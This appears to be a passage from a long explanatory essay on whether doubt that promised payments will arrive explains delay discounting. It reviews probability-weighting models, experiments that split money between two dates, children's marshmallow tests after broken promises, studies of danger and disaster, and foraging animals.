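The immediate $100 was worth about $29 more than the later $110 when both were certain, but only about $3 more when both were risky. Risk removed most of the immediate payment's advantage here, whereas in the Dutch experiment it reversed the preference. But the averages are imprecise. For example, people valued $110 in 30 months 16% more than $100 in 26 months, although it was only 10% larger and came later.

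### How a small, constant risk can produce falling discount rates

Any explanation of these results has to account for why certainty matters so much. Many people prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice offers the same prizes at a quarter of the probability, so anyone who values gambles at their expected value would choose the same prize both times. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and it is related to a paradox that Maurice Allais described in 1953.

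Probability weighting can account for the effect. People value a gamble as if its chance of success were w(p) instead of the stated probability p. A drop from 100% to 80% then lowers the value of a prize by more than a fifth, while a drop from 25% to 20% lowers it by less. A common formula for the weights is

w(p) = exp(-β(-ln p)^α)

When α and β are both 1, people weight rewards by their stated odds. A smaller α means they are more sensitive to small departures from certainty, and a larger β means they are more pessimistic. Typical estimates are about 0.5 for α and 0.95 for β.

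In 2008 Yoram Halevy combined probability weighting with the idea that any future payment might fail to arrive. He needed only a constant, known hazard rate λ, which on its own gives exponential discounting. The chance of payment after a delay D is exp(-λD), so -ln p is simply λD, and the weight becomes

w = exp(-β(λD)^α)

When α is below 1, the discount rate falls as the delay grows. The table uses the typical values of α and β and a 1% risk each week that the payer will default.

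| Delay | Chance of payment | Weight given to that chance | Average loss of value per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99% | 91% | 9.1% |
| 4 weeks | 96% | 83% | 4.7% |
| 26 weeks | 77% | 62% | 1.9% |
| 1 year | 59% | 50% | 1.3% |
| 5 years | 7% | 22% | 0.6% |

A person with these weights values $110 in four weeks at about $91, so they take $100 now. If both payments are pushed back 26 weeks, the $110 is worth about $65 and the $100 about $62, so the person waits for the $110. The same weights reproduce the effect of stated odds. If both payments instead have an added 50% chance of not arriving, the immediate $100 is worth about $45 and the $110 in four weeks about $49, so the person again waits. The added risk lowers the value of the immediate payment more because only that payment had been certain.

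Sozou's model requires people to be uncertain about the hazard and Halevy's does not, so the two models predict different behaviour as time passes. In Halevy's model, the person already knows the hazard and learns nothing from the payer's good behaviour. After 26 weeks, the $100 is certain and the $110 is not, so the person abandons their plan to wait for the $110.

In a simple version of Halevy's model, people multiply every probability below 100% by the same fraction. As a result, they discount all future payments by an extra fixed proportion, but discount exponentially from one future date to the next. Economists call this pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting and usually attribute it to a bias towards the present.

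Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito prove in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* that people who think only the present is certain overvalue the present if and only if they overvalue certainty.

So the same people should show both tendencies, but the evidence is mixed. In 2011 Thomas Epper, Helga Fehr-Duda and Adrian Bruhin found that people whose weights departed further from the stated odds also had discount rates that fell faster with delay. Chapman and Weber, in *Decision biases in intertemporal choice and choice under uncertainty*, found no correlation between the common ratio effect and its equivalent for delay. Each bias was correlated between money and health choices, so their measures picked up some consistent individual differences. Differences in how much people trusted the payer could still have hidden a connection between the two biases.

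### How much doubt the theory needs

Probability weighting makes the implicit-risk hypothesis more plausible because it means small doubts can have large effects. Epper and Fehr-Duda tested whether reasonable doubts would be enough to explain the results of several published experiments. They fixed the weighting parameters at typical values and assumed a 10% annual rate of pure time preference, so they tested a weak form of the hypothesis. For each experiment, they then estimated the annual probability of a payment surviving that best fitted the data.

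In the 2011 experiment, annual discount rates averaged 36.8% for a two-month delay and 29.9% for a four-month delay. With a survival chance of 94.7% a year, the model predicted rates of 37.2% and 29.3%. Fitting Weber and Chapman's data required a survival chance of 87.2%, and the estimates across all the experiments ranged from 82.5% to 94.7%. The model closely predicted several of Weber and Chapman's averages, but it predicted that people would value a guaranteed $110 in four months at about $82, and they valued it at $71.

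These estimates do not show that people had such doubts. The model holds pure time preference fixed, so if people are more impatient than it assumes, the fitted survival chance will be too low. Epper and Fehr-Duda therefore also asked 282 people in German-speaking Switzerland what had influenced their choices between sooner and later payments. About 24% agreed that some kind of uncertainty, such as the possibility that the money would not be delivered, had influenced them.

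People who said uncertainty had affected their choices discounted delayed money more steeply than the others, but valued gambles with stated odds about the same. The model estimated that they gave delayed money an average 77.0% chance per year of still being paid, compared with 87.3% for everyone else. This supports the idea that doubt matters. But the second figure still implies a 13% annual risk of non-payment among people who did not agree that uncertainty had affected their choices. Either they had doubts they did not recognize, or the estimate includes some other reason for discounting. The question also came after the choices, so some people may have cited uncertainty to justify having taken the money early.

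Even with probability weighting, doubt about payment cannot always explain all of the discounting. In the study by Downey and colleagues, people's ratings implied a 98% chance of receiving $1,000 in two months, yet they valued that reward at about $500. With typical weights, a 2% chance of nonpayment would reduce the value by about 13%. The chance of payment would have to be about 59% to halve it.

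The theory may also explain why people mind a delayed risk less than an immediate one: an added risk reduces the value of a promise less if the promise already seems doubtful. With the weights and weekly risk in the table, a 50% chance of an immediate prize is worth about 45% of the certain prize. If the prize is a year away, a 50% chance of it is worth about 70% of the same delayed prize promised for certain. But the theory does not explain why the Tokyo students in Takahashi's study valued delayed money more than their doubts implied, because it predicts that a delayed payment that seems 66% likely to arrive is worth no more than an immediate 66% gamble.

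### Dividing money between two dates

In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) let 80 students in San Diego divide money between two dates instead of choosing one payment. For each of a series of budgets, students had 100 tokens to split however they liked, including putting them all on one date. A token was worth 20 cents at the later date and between 14 and 20 cents at the sooner one. The sooner payment always came after a week, and the later one came 28 or 56 days after that.

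Students made these decisions under six combinations of odds. A ten-sided die, with separate numbers for the two dates, determined whether the risky payments would be made. Students learned the results on the day of the experiment.

| Chance of sooner payment | Chance of later payment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 100% |
| 40% | 50% |

Andreoni and Sprenger tried to remove any other doubt about payment. The students all lived on campus and had locked mailboxes. Students addressed their own envelopes, wrote the amounts and dates inside, and would receive personal cheques from Andreoni by campus mail. They also had his business card, with a promise that he would have any missing payment delivered by hand. Every student got at least $5 on each date, so choosing a single date did not save them a trip to cash a cheque. In a survey, all 80 said they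 believed they would be paid.

Even so, Andreoni and Sprenger estimated that the students discounted money at about 30% a year. This is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that doubt is the only cause of discounting, because a yes-or-no question does not detect slight doubts. With the typical probability weights, a risk of about 2% a year would be enough to produce that discount rate over the delays in the experiment. The hypothesis is hard to test if doubts too small for people to report can have effects this large.

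#### Certain payments and risky ones

In standard theory, people should divide their tokens the same way whether both payments have a 100% chance of arriving or both have a 50% chance. If u is the benefit of a payment and d is the discount for the later date, the value of a division is u(sooner) + d × u(later) when payment is certain. A 50% chance of each payment halves the value of every division, so the best division stays the same.

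Students put every token on a single date in about 81% of their decisions when payment was certain, but in only 26% when the odds of payment were 50%. When waiting earned no interest, they put more money on the sooner date if payment was certain than if it was risky. As the interest rate rose, they moved certain money to the later date much more quickly than risky money, until they were putting less certain money than risky money on the sooner date. About 85% of students divided their tokens differently in the two conditions at least once, and those students did so in more than 80% of their decisions.

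Andreoni and Sprenger argued that probability weighting could not explain this crossover. Weighting might make the sooner payment more or less attractive, but it should have the same direction of effect at every interest rate. They suggested that people value certainty for its own sake, and that money in the present has extra appeal because it is certain.

The other conditions support the idea that certainty is attractive at any date. When the odds were 100% for the sooner payment and 80% for the later one, students put about 15 percentage points more of their budget on the sooner date than when the odds were 50% and 40%. When only the later payment was certain, they put about 16 points more on the later date than when the odds were 40% and 50%. Standard theory predicted choices well when neither payment was certain. Estimates from the condition with two 50% chances predicted behaviour accurately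 in the 50%/40% condition and somewhat less accurately in the 40%/50% condition.

#### Not putting all the tokens on one date

Three comments on *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, all published under the same title in 2015, gave another reason for splitting risky money between two dates. Splitting lowers the chance of getting nothing. Suppose a student has $20 to allocate, and each date's payment has a 50% chance of being made. If the student puts all $20 on one date, the chance of getting nothing is 50%. Putting $10 on each date lowers it to 25%, because separate die numbers determine whether each payment is made. Splitting has no such benefit when both payments are certain.

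Cheung (2015) tested this by using one lottery to settle both payments, so that students received either both or neither. The difference between certain and risky choices fell by half, and it disappeared when people chose between payments from a list and could not divide their money. Spreading risk therefore explains at least part of the original result. It can't explain what Keren and Roelofsma found, because their participants could not divide their money.

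Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) showed that probability weighting can predict the results after all, provided people consider the risks of the two payments together. Miao and Zhong (2015) tested a wider range of risk conditions and concluded that people have separate attitudes to risk and to spreading money over time, with no special preference for certainty. Several existing economic theories allow for this separation.

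Schmidt objects in a further comment, *Risk Preferences may be Time Preferences*, that the original analysis treats income as if people spent it on the day it arrived. A student with savings can draw on them before a later payment arrives, or save an early payment. If both payments are certain, the student should therefore choose whichever date offers the better return. Risky payments make the student's total wealth uncertain, which is a reason to spread the risk. Schmidt concludes that standard theory can account for the results.

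Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) replied to three published comments, arguing that these strengthened their case. They still held that the risk of non-payment can look like a bias towards the present, and that researchers cannot use people's attitudes to risk to measure how evenly they want to spread payments over time. Cheung's *Eliciting Utility Curvature in Time Preference* (2019) supports the second point. In choices about time, the benefit of extra money declined as amounts grew, but much less than in choices about risk.

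This separation weakens the strong form of the implicit-risk hypothesis, which assumes that people value a delayed payment exactly like an immediate gamble. It does not refute the hypothesis as a whole. The separation concerns how the benefit of money changes with the amount, so people could still value a delayed payment less because they doubt it will arrive.

*Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) avoids the problem of income and spending by studying work. Workers divided about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, deciding once two days in advance and again when the work was about to start. They were far more biased towards putting off immediate work when the consequence of their decision was certain than when it was risky.

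Halevy's theory predicts this difference. But workers may also find it easier to resist temptation when they might not have to act on their decision. That would produce the same result even if they had no doubts about the later work.

### Adding or multiplying the effects of delay and risk

Rewards outside the laboratory are often both delayed and risky. Keren and Roelofsma found no significant interaction between the effects of delay and risk and suggested that the two add, but they tested only a few probabilities. In 2015 Ariana Vanderveldt, Leonard Green and Joel Myerson proposed multiplying the hyperbolic formulas for delay and probability, which fitted their participants' choices better than adding the effects.

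The strong form of the implicit-risk hypothesis makes a prediction of its own. Suppose delay alone reduces the value of a reward to A/(1 + x), and stated odds alone reduce it to A/(1 + y). If doubt is the only reason for discounting, a payment arrives only if it survives both the delay and the lottery. Multiplying the two chances and putting the combined odds into the probability-discounting formula gives

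V = A/(1 + x + y + xy/h)

where h is again how heavily the person discounts risk. If h is 1, the result is the same as multiplication, and if h is higher, the interaction is smaller.

Weber and Chapman's averages allow a rough comparison. A 26-month delay reduced the value of $100 to $41.11, so x is 1.43. A 50% chance reduced it to $38.32, so y and h are both 1.61.

| How delay and risk combine | Formula | Predicted value of a 50% chance of $100 in 26 months |
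|---|---|---|
| Addition | A/(1 + x + y) | $24.74 |
| Strong implicit-risk hypothesis | A/(1 + x + y + xy/h) | $18.27 |
| Multiplication | A/(1 + x + y + xy) | $15.75 |

The observed average was $23.34, which is closest to the prediction from addition. For a 50% chance of $110 in 30 months, the observed value was about $24, which is closest to the strong form's prediction of about $21. Addition predicts $28 and multiplication $18. One set of hypothetical choices cannot settle the matter, particularly since some of the averages are odd, but the calculation does show that comparing only addition with multiplication does not test the hypothesis.

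### Are hyperbolic patterns mistakes?

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) argue in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* that people approximate the value of a delayed payment because it is difficult to work out. Their answers then respond too little to the length of the delay, so they discount too much for short delays and too little for long ones, which looks like hyperbolic discounting. This explanation requires neither doubt that the payment will arrive nor a preference for the present.

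The key experiment tested this by removing the delay but keeping the arithmetic. People valued an amount of money that would shrink a set number of times and then be paid immediately. For example, $50 might shrink by 4% twelve times, leaving $30.64. Nobody had to wait or trust a promise about the future, and the correct answer followed exponential discounting exactly.

People's answers were still about as hyperbolic as when they valued delayed payments. This can happen if, for example, someone who is unsure of the answer moves their estimate three tenths of the way towards half of the original amount.

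| Times that $100 shrinks by 4% | Correct value | Person's estimate | Shrinkage per step implied by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96 | $82 | 17.8% |
| 12 | $61 | $58 | 4.5% |
| 36 | $23 | $31 | 3.2% |

The person seems very impatient over one step and much more patient over many, although every step is the same.

Enke and colleagues found further signs that mistakes contribute to ordinary discounting. People who gave inconsistent answers when a question was repeated, or who doubted that they had chosen well, discounted more hyperbolically. Describing the delays and payments in a mathematically harder way also made discounting more hyperbolic. People who valued shrinking money least accurately tended to treat delayed money similarly (the correlation between the two tasks was 0.34). Enke and colleagues estimate that errors account for about 85% of the fall in discount rates as delays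 lengthen.

Enke and colleagues' results also challenge one argument for probability weighting. People often discount more over two short periods taken separately than over the same period taken at once. Epper and Fehr-Duda can explain this as a dislike of facing uncertainty in stages. But Enke and colleagues found an equally strong effect with shrinking money, where payment was certain. They also point to growing evidence that probability weighting itself comes from the difficulty of evaluating gambles. If so, people may treat delay and risk alike because they make similar mistakes with both, without thinking of delay as a risk.

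Complexity does not explain why people became more patient when the earlier of two payments moved from the present into the future. This change was unrelated to how unsure they were of their choices, and it did not occur with shrinking money. Keren and Roelofsma found that the same change almost disappeared when both payments were risky. Doubt about the future could therefore explain why people favour an immediate payment, while mistakes explain much of the way discounting slows over long delays.

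#### Mistakes in judging the chance of payment

Similar mistakes could produce the hyperbolic curves that Takahashi and colleagues found when they asked people how likely they were to be paid. Suppose someone believes in a constant risk that leaves a 60% chance of payment after one year. The correct figure is 8% after five years and almost zero after 25. If the person again moves each answer three tenths of the way towards 50%, they will report 57%, 20% and 15% for the three dates. Those figures imply an average annual risk of 43% over one year but only 7% over 25 years. A researcher might conclude that the person is unsure how large the risk is, as in Sozou's model, when the person has only compounded it badly.

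This may also explain part of the correlation of 0.37 that Luhmann and Bixter found between the shapes of people's survival curves and their discounting curves. People who respond too little to differences in one task may do the same in another. But errors in compounding cannot explain why the students in their study trusted something more the longer it had already lasted, because each question covered a single further period and required no compounding. A tendency to answer near the middle of the scale would have made this rise in trust smaller.

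Researchers could test the explanation by telling people that a payer has a constant 1% risk of defaulting each week, then asking them how likely payment is after a month, a year and five years. If the answers form a hyperbola like the one for ratings of an ordinary promise, the shape of people's ratings is weak evidence of whether they believe the risk is constant.

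## Unreliable promises, dangerous environments and foraging animals

Outside the laboratory, people have to judge for themselves how likely someone is to keep a promise. They judge from the promiser's behaviour and reputation, and perhaps from how safe their own lives have been. Some researchers have tested whether these judgements affect discounting by varying how trustworthy the person offering the reward is. Others have compared safe places with dangerous ones, or asked whether impatience helps foraging animals to survive.

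### Children who see promises broken

Kidd and colleagues gave 28 children, aged three and a half to nearly six, a reason to trust or distrust a researcher before the marshmallow test. Each child could use some worn crayons straight away or wait while the researcher fetched better art supplies. She came back after two and a half minutes, either with a tray of supplies or with an apology that there were none. She then did the same with stickers. Finally, she put down a marshmallow, promised a second one if the child waited, and left for up to 15 minutes.

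In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, Pesch and Koenig (2018) adapted the procedure for 75 children aged three and four. They added a group in which the researcher said she was keeping the best supplies for herself but still brought back another set for the child.

| Study and researcher's earlier behaviour | Average wait | Waited the full 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
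| Kidd: kept her promises | 12 min 2 s | 9 of 14 |
| Kidd: broke her promises | 3 min 2 s | 1 of 14 |
| Pesch and Koenig: kept her promises | 12 min 14 s | 18 of 25 |
| Pesch and Koenig: broke her promises | 8 min 55 s | 10 of 25 |
| Pesch and Koenig: kept the best for herself | 6 min 34 s | 7 of 25 |

Broken promises shortened the average wait by nine minutes in the first study and by just over three in the second. Richard Aslin, one of Kidd's co-authors, had expected a difference of about a minute, according to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*. The first study had 14 children in each group, so it could easily have overestimated the effect. A 2020 study at the University of Michigan repeated the procedure with 60 children in their own schools and also found a smaller effect than Kidd's, according to Silicon Canals, an online news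 site.

A Costa Rican version had too few impatient children to be a good test. In *Delay of Gratification in Costa Rican Preschoolers*, Chaverri-Chaves, Conejo and colleagues (2022) found that 63 of 67 children went 12 minutes without finishing the treat. The researchers measured how long children took to first touch the treat only because so few had eaten it. The median time was 86 seconds when an earlier promise had been kept and 33 seconds when it had been broken, but touching a treat is not the same as giving up on a second one.

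Children may also have waited less because missing out on the art supplies upset them and weakened their self-control. Neither Kidd nor Pesch and Koenig found differences in mood between their groups. Pesch and Koenig also describe an experiment by Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata in which the adult's dishonesty had nothing to do with a reward. Preschoolers still waited less for an adult who had lied about her own misbehaviour than for one who had admitted it.

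The behaviour of the children who heard that the researcher was keeping the best supplies is harder to explain. Waiting had got them something, but they waited no longer than the children who had got nothing. They may have thought a selfish adult was less likely to come back with a marshmallow, or they may have been less willing to do what she asked. When children divided coins between the researcher and a stranger, they gave the researcher the larger share in 72% of trials if she had kept her promises, compared with about 50% in the other two groups. Her behaviour did not affect whether the children believed what she told them about where objects were hidden.

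A promise can also help when a partner, rather than the adult, might let the child down. In *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (2025), five- and six-year-olds waited longer if a partner had promised to wait too than if the partner had sounded unsure. The promise made the partner seem more reliable, but it may also have made the children feel obliged to do their part.

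#### Why doubt alone would not end the wait

In most discounting tasks, choosing the later reward means giving up the earlier one, but in the marshmallow test, a child who waits still has the first marshmallow. If the adult never returns, the child has lost only time. A child who doubted the promise but did not mind waiting would therefore have no reason to stop, unless they feared that someone would take the first marshmallow away. Doubt makes waiting less worthwhile, but impatience is usually why a child minds waiting. The results are therefore good evidence that doubt affects waiting, but they do not support the strong form of the implicit-risk hypothesis.

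Children also have to keep deciding whether to wait. McGuire and Kable (2013), in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, argue that it can be rational to start waiting and then give up if you don't know when the reward will come. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the adult will be back in five minutes and a 20% chance that she will take an hour. The expected wait is 16 minutes at the start, but if she isn't back after five minutes, 55 minutes remain. A child who is willing to wait 16 minutes but not 55 should then eat the marshmallow. McGuire and Kable found that in several everyday situations, people expect a longer remaining wait the longer they have already waited.

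This is the reverse of Sozou's model, where a reward that has not yet disappeared seems safer as time passes. In the marshmallow test, the reward seems less promising the longer the adult stays away.

A calculation of our own shows how this could magnify a modest difference in trust. Suppose an adult who intends to return is equally likely to do so at any moment, with an average wait of five minutes, and an adult who does not intend to return never comes back. If a child starts with confidence p, the odds that the adult is still coming after t minutes are

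(p/(1 - p)) × exp(-t/5)

If the child gives up when the reward seems as likely to arrive as not, a starting confidence of 92% leads to a wait of about 12 minutes, and a starting confidence of 65% to a wait of about 3 minutes. These match the average waits in Kidd's two groups. The assumptions are arbitrary, but the example shows that children can wait four times as long without being four times as trusting.

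### Adults and untrustworthy characters

In *Delaying gratification depends on social trust*, Michaelson, de la Vega and colleagues (2013) varied how trustworthy the payer seemed without giving or withholding any rewards. In their first experiment, 78 American adults read about a trustworthy, an untrustworthy and a neutral character, then chose between smaller immediate and larger delayed hypothetical sums from each one. Participants were least willing to wait for money from the untrustworthy character. On a log-odds scale, willingness to wait differed about three times as much between the untrustworthy and neutral characters as between the neutral and trustworthy ones.

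Participants could have guessed the purpose of the experiment because everyone saw all three characters and rated their trustworthiness before choosing. In the second experiment, each person therefore read about only one character, shown with a computer-generated face designed to look more or less trustworthy, and gave the ratings last. The analysis included 138 people, who chose between $5 at once and $11 to $34 after 4 to 150 days. Those who read about the untrustworthy character discounted more steeply than the others, by about 0.7 standard deviations when converted from the reported test statistic. There was no detectable difference between the trustworthy and neutral groups. Similarly, the reminder made students much less willing to wait, but the "100% chance" label had no clear effect.

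The experiment doesn't show whether distrust grows with delay, as the implicit-risk hypothesis requires. Suppose someone thinks an untrustworthy acquaintance breaks half of all promises, whether they are for tomorrow or next year. If doubt were their only reason for discounting, they would value $20 due on either date at $10. Michaelson and colleagues summarized each person's choices with a single k, which would be high in this case even though the delay made no difference. To test the hypothesis more directly, researchers could check whether the gap between how people value rewards from trustworthy and untrustworthy characters widens at longer delays.

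### Disliking the wait itself when the outcome is uncertain

Uncertainty could also make waiting unpleasant without making the reward seem less likely. Psychologists use a questionnaire to measure intolerance of uncertainty, meaning how distressing and unacceptable a person finds not knowing what will happen. Someone who scores high might take a worse gamble to find out the result sooner.

Luhmann, Ishida and Hajcak (2011), in *Intolerance of Uncertainty and Decisions About Delayed, Probabilistic Rewards*, tested this with 49 students. In each of 100 rounds, students could take a 50% chance of 4 cents immediately or wait between 5 and 20 seconds for a 70% chance of 6 cents. The later gamble was worth 4.2 cents on average and the earlier one only 2. Taking the earlier gamble saved no time, because the next round started later to make up the difference. Students therefore had no financial reason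 to take the earlier gamble, and taking it could only spare them from spending the delay in suspense.

Students waited in 60% of rounds. After Luhmann and colleagues adjusted for general anxiety and ordinary delay discounting, students who were more intolerant of uncertainty waited less (standardized effect of -0.49). Without this adjustment, the correlation between intolerance of uncertainty and waiting was not significant. Anxiety and intolerance of uncertainty were closely related (a correlation of 0.66), so their effects are hard to separate in a sample of 49.

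In *Hating waiting*, Tanovic, Hajcak and Joormann (2018) doubled the rewards and found that 56 students waited in 84% of rounds. The 35 who sometimes refused to wait scored 0.62 standard deviations higher than the 21 who always waited on the part of the questionnaire that measures how far uncertainty paralyses people. They did not score reliably higher on the other part, about wanting to know what is coming, or on the whole questionnaire. Among these 35, intolerance of uncertainty was unrelated to how often they refused.

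Cobos, Quintero and colleagues (2024) later repeated the original task with a much larger sample of 313 students in Málaga, having published their plan in advance. In *Intolerance of uncertainty does not significantly predict decisions about delayed, probabilistic rewards*, they describe the relationship as "virtually negligible" and conclude that the task cannot detect it. The earlier result was probably a chance finding.

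There may still be a weak connection between anxiety and ordinary discounting. *Delay discounting and anxiety* (Domínguez Rojas and Velo Higueras, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 12,728 people in total. Twelve studies found that more anxious people discounted significantly more steeply, but some of the correlations were tiny, such as 0.08 among 1,010 Italian adolescents. In one experiment in the review, making people anxious did not increase their discounting. Anxious people may discount more steeply because they doubt they will be paid, or because urgent problems make money more useful to them now.

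### Danger, disaster and war

If broken promises make children impatient within minutes, years of living with danger might have a lasting effect on adults. Margo Wilson and Martin Daly reported in 1997 that Chicago neighbourhoods with lower life expectancy had more homicides, even when they excluded homicides from life expectancy. They suggested that people who expect shorter lives discount the future more and take more risks, but they did not measure discounting. In 2017, Adam Bulley and Gillian Pepper compared 46 countries and found that fewer people chose a larger, later payment in countries with lower life expectancy, even after accounting for national income.

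Even in extremely violent places, the risk of death is too small to explain such choices directly. A homicide rate of 150 per 100,000 a year would add only 0.15 percentage points to an annual discount rate. If danger makes people much more impatient, it must do so in some other way. Promised payments may also be less reliable in dangerous places, or people may react to danger more strongly than the odds justify.

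In 2012, Maarten Voors and colleagues found that people in Burundi from communities with more violence during the civil war discounted delayed money more steeply, but were also more willing to take risks. Their willingness to take risks makes the steeper discounting harder to explain under the strong form of the hypothesis, in which k is the expected hazard multiplied by the dislike of risk, h. If violence had reduced h by a fifth, the expected hazard would have had to rise by more than a quarter for discounting to increase at all. Violence could have raised it that much by reducing trust, but it could also have made people more impatient or in greater need of cash.

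Studies of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami have produced conflicting results about patience. Alessandra Cassar, Andrew Healy and Carl von Kessler found that Thai villagers who had lived through it were more impatient than others years later. Michael Callen found that, in a sample of Sri Lankan workers, those exposed to the tsunami were more patient. People might conclude from a catastrophe that the future is unreliable, but they might also learn the value of savings, or receive help from neighbours and aid agencies that makes promises more believable.

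Income is a particular problem for this kind of research. A family that has lost its house may take $50 today over $100 in six months because it needs a roof, even if it is certain the $100 will come. A poor family may do the same if it could otherwise borrow only at a very high interest rate. Aid has the opposite effect, because people with cash in hand can wait more easily. Researchers can adjust for income, but surveys rarely record every debt or urgent expense.

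Stress is another possible cause, since fear and grief may affect how people choose without changing what they expect from a payer. Selection also matters, because patient people may be more likely to save enough money to leave a dangerous district. The people who remain would then be less patient even if danger had not changed anyone's patience. After a disaster, researchers can study only survivors who still live in the area or whom they can trace. Callen argued that selective exposure, migration and changes in the local economy did not explain the Sri Lankan result.

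Similar problems affect research on children's homes. In the Costa Rican study, children from homes with fewer amenities, such as a computer or hot water, touched the treat after a median of 33 seconds, compared with 98 seconds for the others. Silicon Canals describes a 2018 study of 918 children in which those who waited longer at age four did better at school at 15. Adjusting for family background, early ability and home environment reduced this association by about two thirds. Kidd and colleagues suggest that an unreliable upbringing may explain part of the link between waiting and later success. These figures fit that idea, but they would look much the same if money or early ability mattered and trust did not.

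### Foraging animals

Foraging animals sometimes lose food while they wait for it. In 1986 the economist John Kagel, the psychologist Leonard Green and the ecologist Thomas Caraco considered whether discounting could be an adaptation to this risk. If competitors or predators often interrupt a wait, an animal that prefers food now could eat more than one that ignores the risk.

However, the risk would have to be enormous to explain how steeply animals discount. In experiments by Jeffrey Stevens, Alexandra Rosati and colleagues, several species of primate chose between two pieces of food immediately and six after a delay. The researchers lengthened the delay until the animals were indifferent. If an animal values food in proportion to its amount and discounts only because of a constant hazard λ, then exp(-λD) = 1/3 at the delay D where it is indifferent, so λ = (ln 3)/D. The table shows approximate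 delays from the experiments and our calculations of the hazard.

| Species | Delay accepted for three times the food | Hazard needed | Chance that food would last a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarin | 8 seconds | 14% per second | 0.03% |
| Common marmoset | 14 seconds | 8% per second | 0.9% |
| Bonobo | 74 seconds | 1.5% per second | 41% |
| Chimpanzee | 2 minutes | 0.9% per second | 58% |

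For interruptions alone to explain its impatience, a tamarin would have to lose its food after an average of about seven seconds. No animal that had to wait for food could live like that. The required hazard stays high under other assumptions. If six pieces of food were worth only twice as much to a tamarin as two, the hazard would still have to be about 9% per second. If the tamarin were unsure of the hazard, Sozou's formula would require an average of 25% per second. Interruptions might explain a small part of animals' impatience, but not most of it.

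Henly and colleagues tested the argument directly in 2008 by varying how often interruptions deprived captive blue jays of the food they were waiting for. If the birds calculated the risk, more frequent interruptions should have made them choose immediate food much more often. Their preference changed little, if at all. However, Michaelson and colleagues cite research on bonobos as evidence that animals become more inclined to take immediate rewards when an experimenter delivers food inconsistently.

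#### A foraging rule that fails in the laboratory

In a 2010 review of adaptive explanations of impulsivity, Jeffrey Stevens and David Stephens described an alternative to interruption. Animals may simply take whichever option gives more food per second until the next meal, a rule that works well in the wild but badly in the usual laboratory choice. This resembles the earlier account of the hyperbola, in which an animal compares rates of food intake.

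Suppose a bird in an experiment waits 60 seconds between trials, and in each trial chooses between two pieces of food after 5 seconds and four pieces after 20. Over many trials, the smaller reward yields 2/65 = 0.03 pieces a second and the larger one 4/80 = 0.05, so the bird should wait for the larger one. But a bird following the rule divides each amount only by the delay before the food arrives, leaving out the 60 seconds between trials. It compares 2/5 = 0.4 with 4/20 = 0.2 and takes the smaller reward.

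Suppose the bird is feeding in a bush. It takes 60 seconds to fly to each new bush and another 5 seconds to find two berries. The bird can then leave, or stay another 15 seconds to find two more. Leaving early yields 0.03 berries a second and staying yields 0.05, as in the laboratory. This time the rule correctly favors staying, because it compares two more berries in 15 seconds (0.13 a second) with two berries from the next bush in 65 seconds (0.03 a second).

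This is not a coincidence. Let g and G be the smaller and larger amounts of food, t and T the times needed to find them, and τ the travel time. Staying gives the better long-term rate when

G/(τ + T) > g/(τ + t)

and rearranging this gives

(G - g)/(T - t) > g/(τ + t)

which is the comparison the rule makes. An animal could therefore seem very impatient in an experiment because it is using a rule that maximizes its food intake when it forages in patches. Stephens and Dack Anderson found evidence for this in 2001, when blue jays did better in a patch-like version of a choice than in an equivalent choice between separate rewards. The explanation requires no risk of losing the food.

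Foraging habits may also explain differences between species. Stevens and colleagues pointed out that marmosets feed on tree gum, which they have to wait for, while tamarins depend more on insects, which they must catch quickly. This fits marmosets' greater patience, although two species are too few to rule out other explanations.

### An evolved tendency or a present belief

Evolution could have made animals and people impatient because delayed rewards were often lost, even if no individual thinks about that risk when choosing. A person would then want a reward sooner even when certain of receiving it later, which would look like pure time preference in an experiment. The evolutionary claim could therefore be true even if the implicit-risk hypothesis, which is about present beliefs, were false.

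Burk and Averbeck (2023) illustrate the difference with a simulation in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, in which artificial agents chose between immediate and delayed rewards. At each step of a delay, the reward survived with a fixed probability, and each agent had its own estimate of that probability. Agents also multiplied the reward's value by a discount factor for every step, which was 0.99 for patient agents and 0.6 for impulsive ones.

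In one test, both kinds of agent expected a reward to have a 0.99 probability of surviving each step, but the true probability was 0.55. The table shows our calculation for a reward three steps away.

| | Chance the agent expects | True chance | Value the agent gives the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient agent | 97% | 17% | 94% of its amount |
| Impulsive agent | 97% | 17% | 21% of its amount |

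The impulsive agent's valuation of the delayed reward was close to the true chance of getting it, although the agent wrongly believed that the reward was almost certain to arrive. Impulsive agents collected more on average in this unreliable setting, because patient agents always chose the delayed reward. When rewards were more reliable than the agents expected, the patient ones did better. Natural selection could similarly favour impatience in animals that never estimate a risk.

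Burk and Averbeck note that, mathematically, a low discount factor can be indistinguishable from a belief that the future is unpredictable. An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 and an expected survival of 0.99 per step makes the same choices as one with a discount factor of 0.99 and an expected survival of 0.6. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by changing the information about a particular reward, which should alter a belief but not a fixed tendency.

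The trust experiments are therefore better evidence of present beliefs than comparisons between safe and dangerous places. Children randomly assigned to a reliable adult waited longer than those assigned to an unreliable one, and the only evolved trait that could explain this difference is an ability to learn whom to trust. Mahrer found that broken promises affected only later offers from the same person, which also suggests a belief about that person rather than a general change in patience. Captive animals, however, remain impatient over many trials in which the experimenter always delivers the food. Either they fail to learn that waiting is safe, or they discount for a reason unrelated to the present risk.

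Someone who grew up with unreliable adults might expect every new payer to cheat them, or might have become impatient in general, even with a bank they trust completely. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing people with different upbringings who are equally sure of being paid. If those from less reliable homes still discount more steeply, distrust of the payer cannot be the reason.
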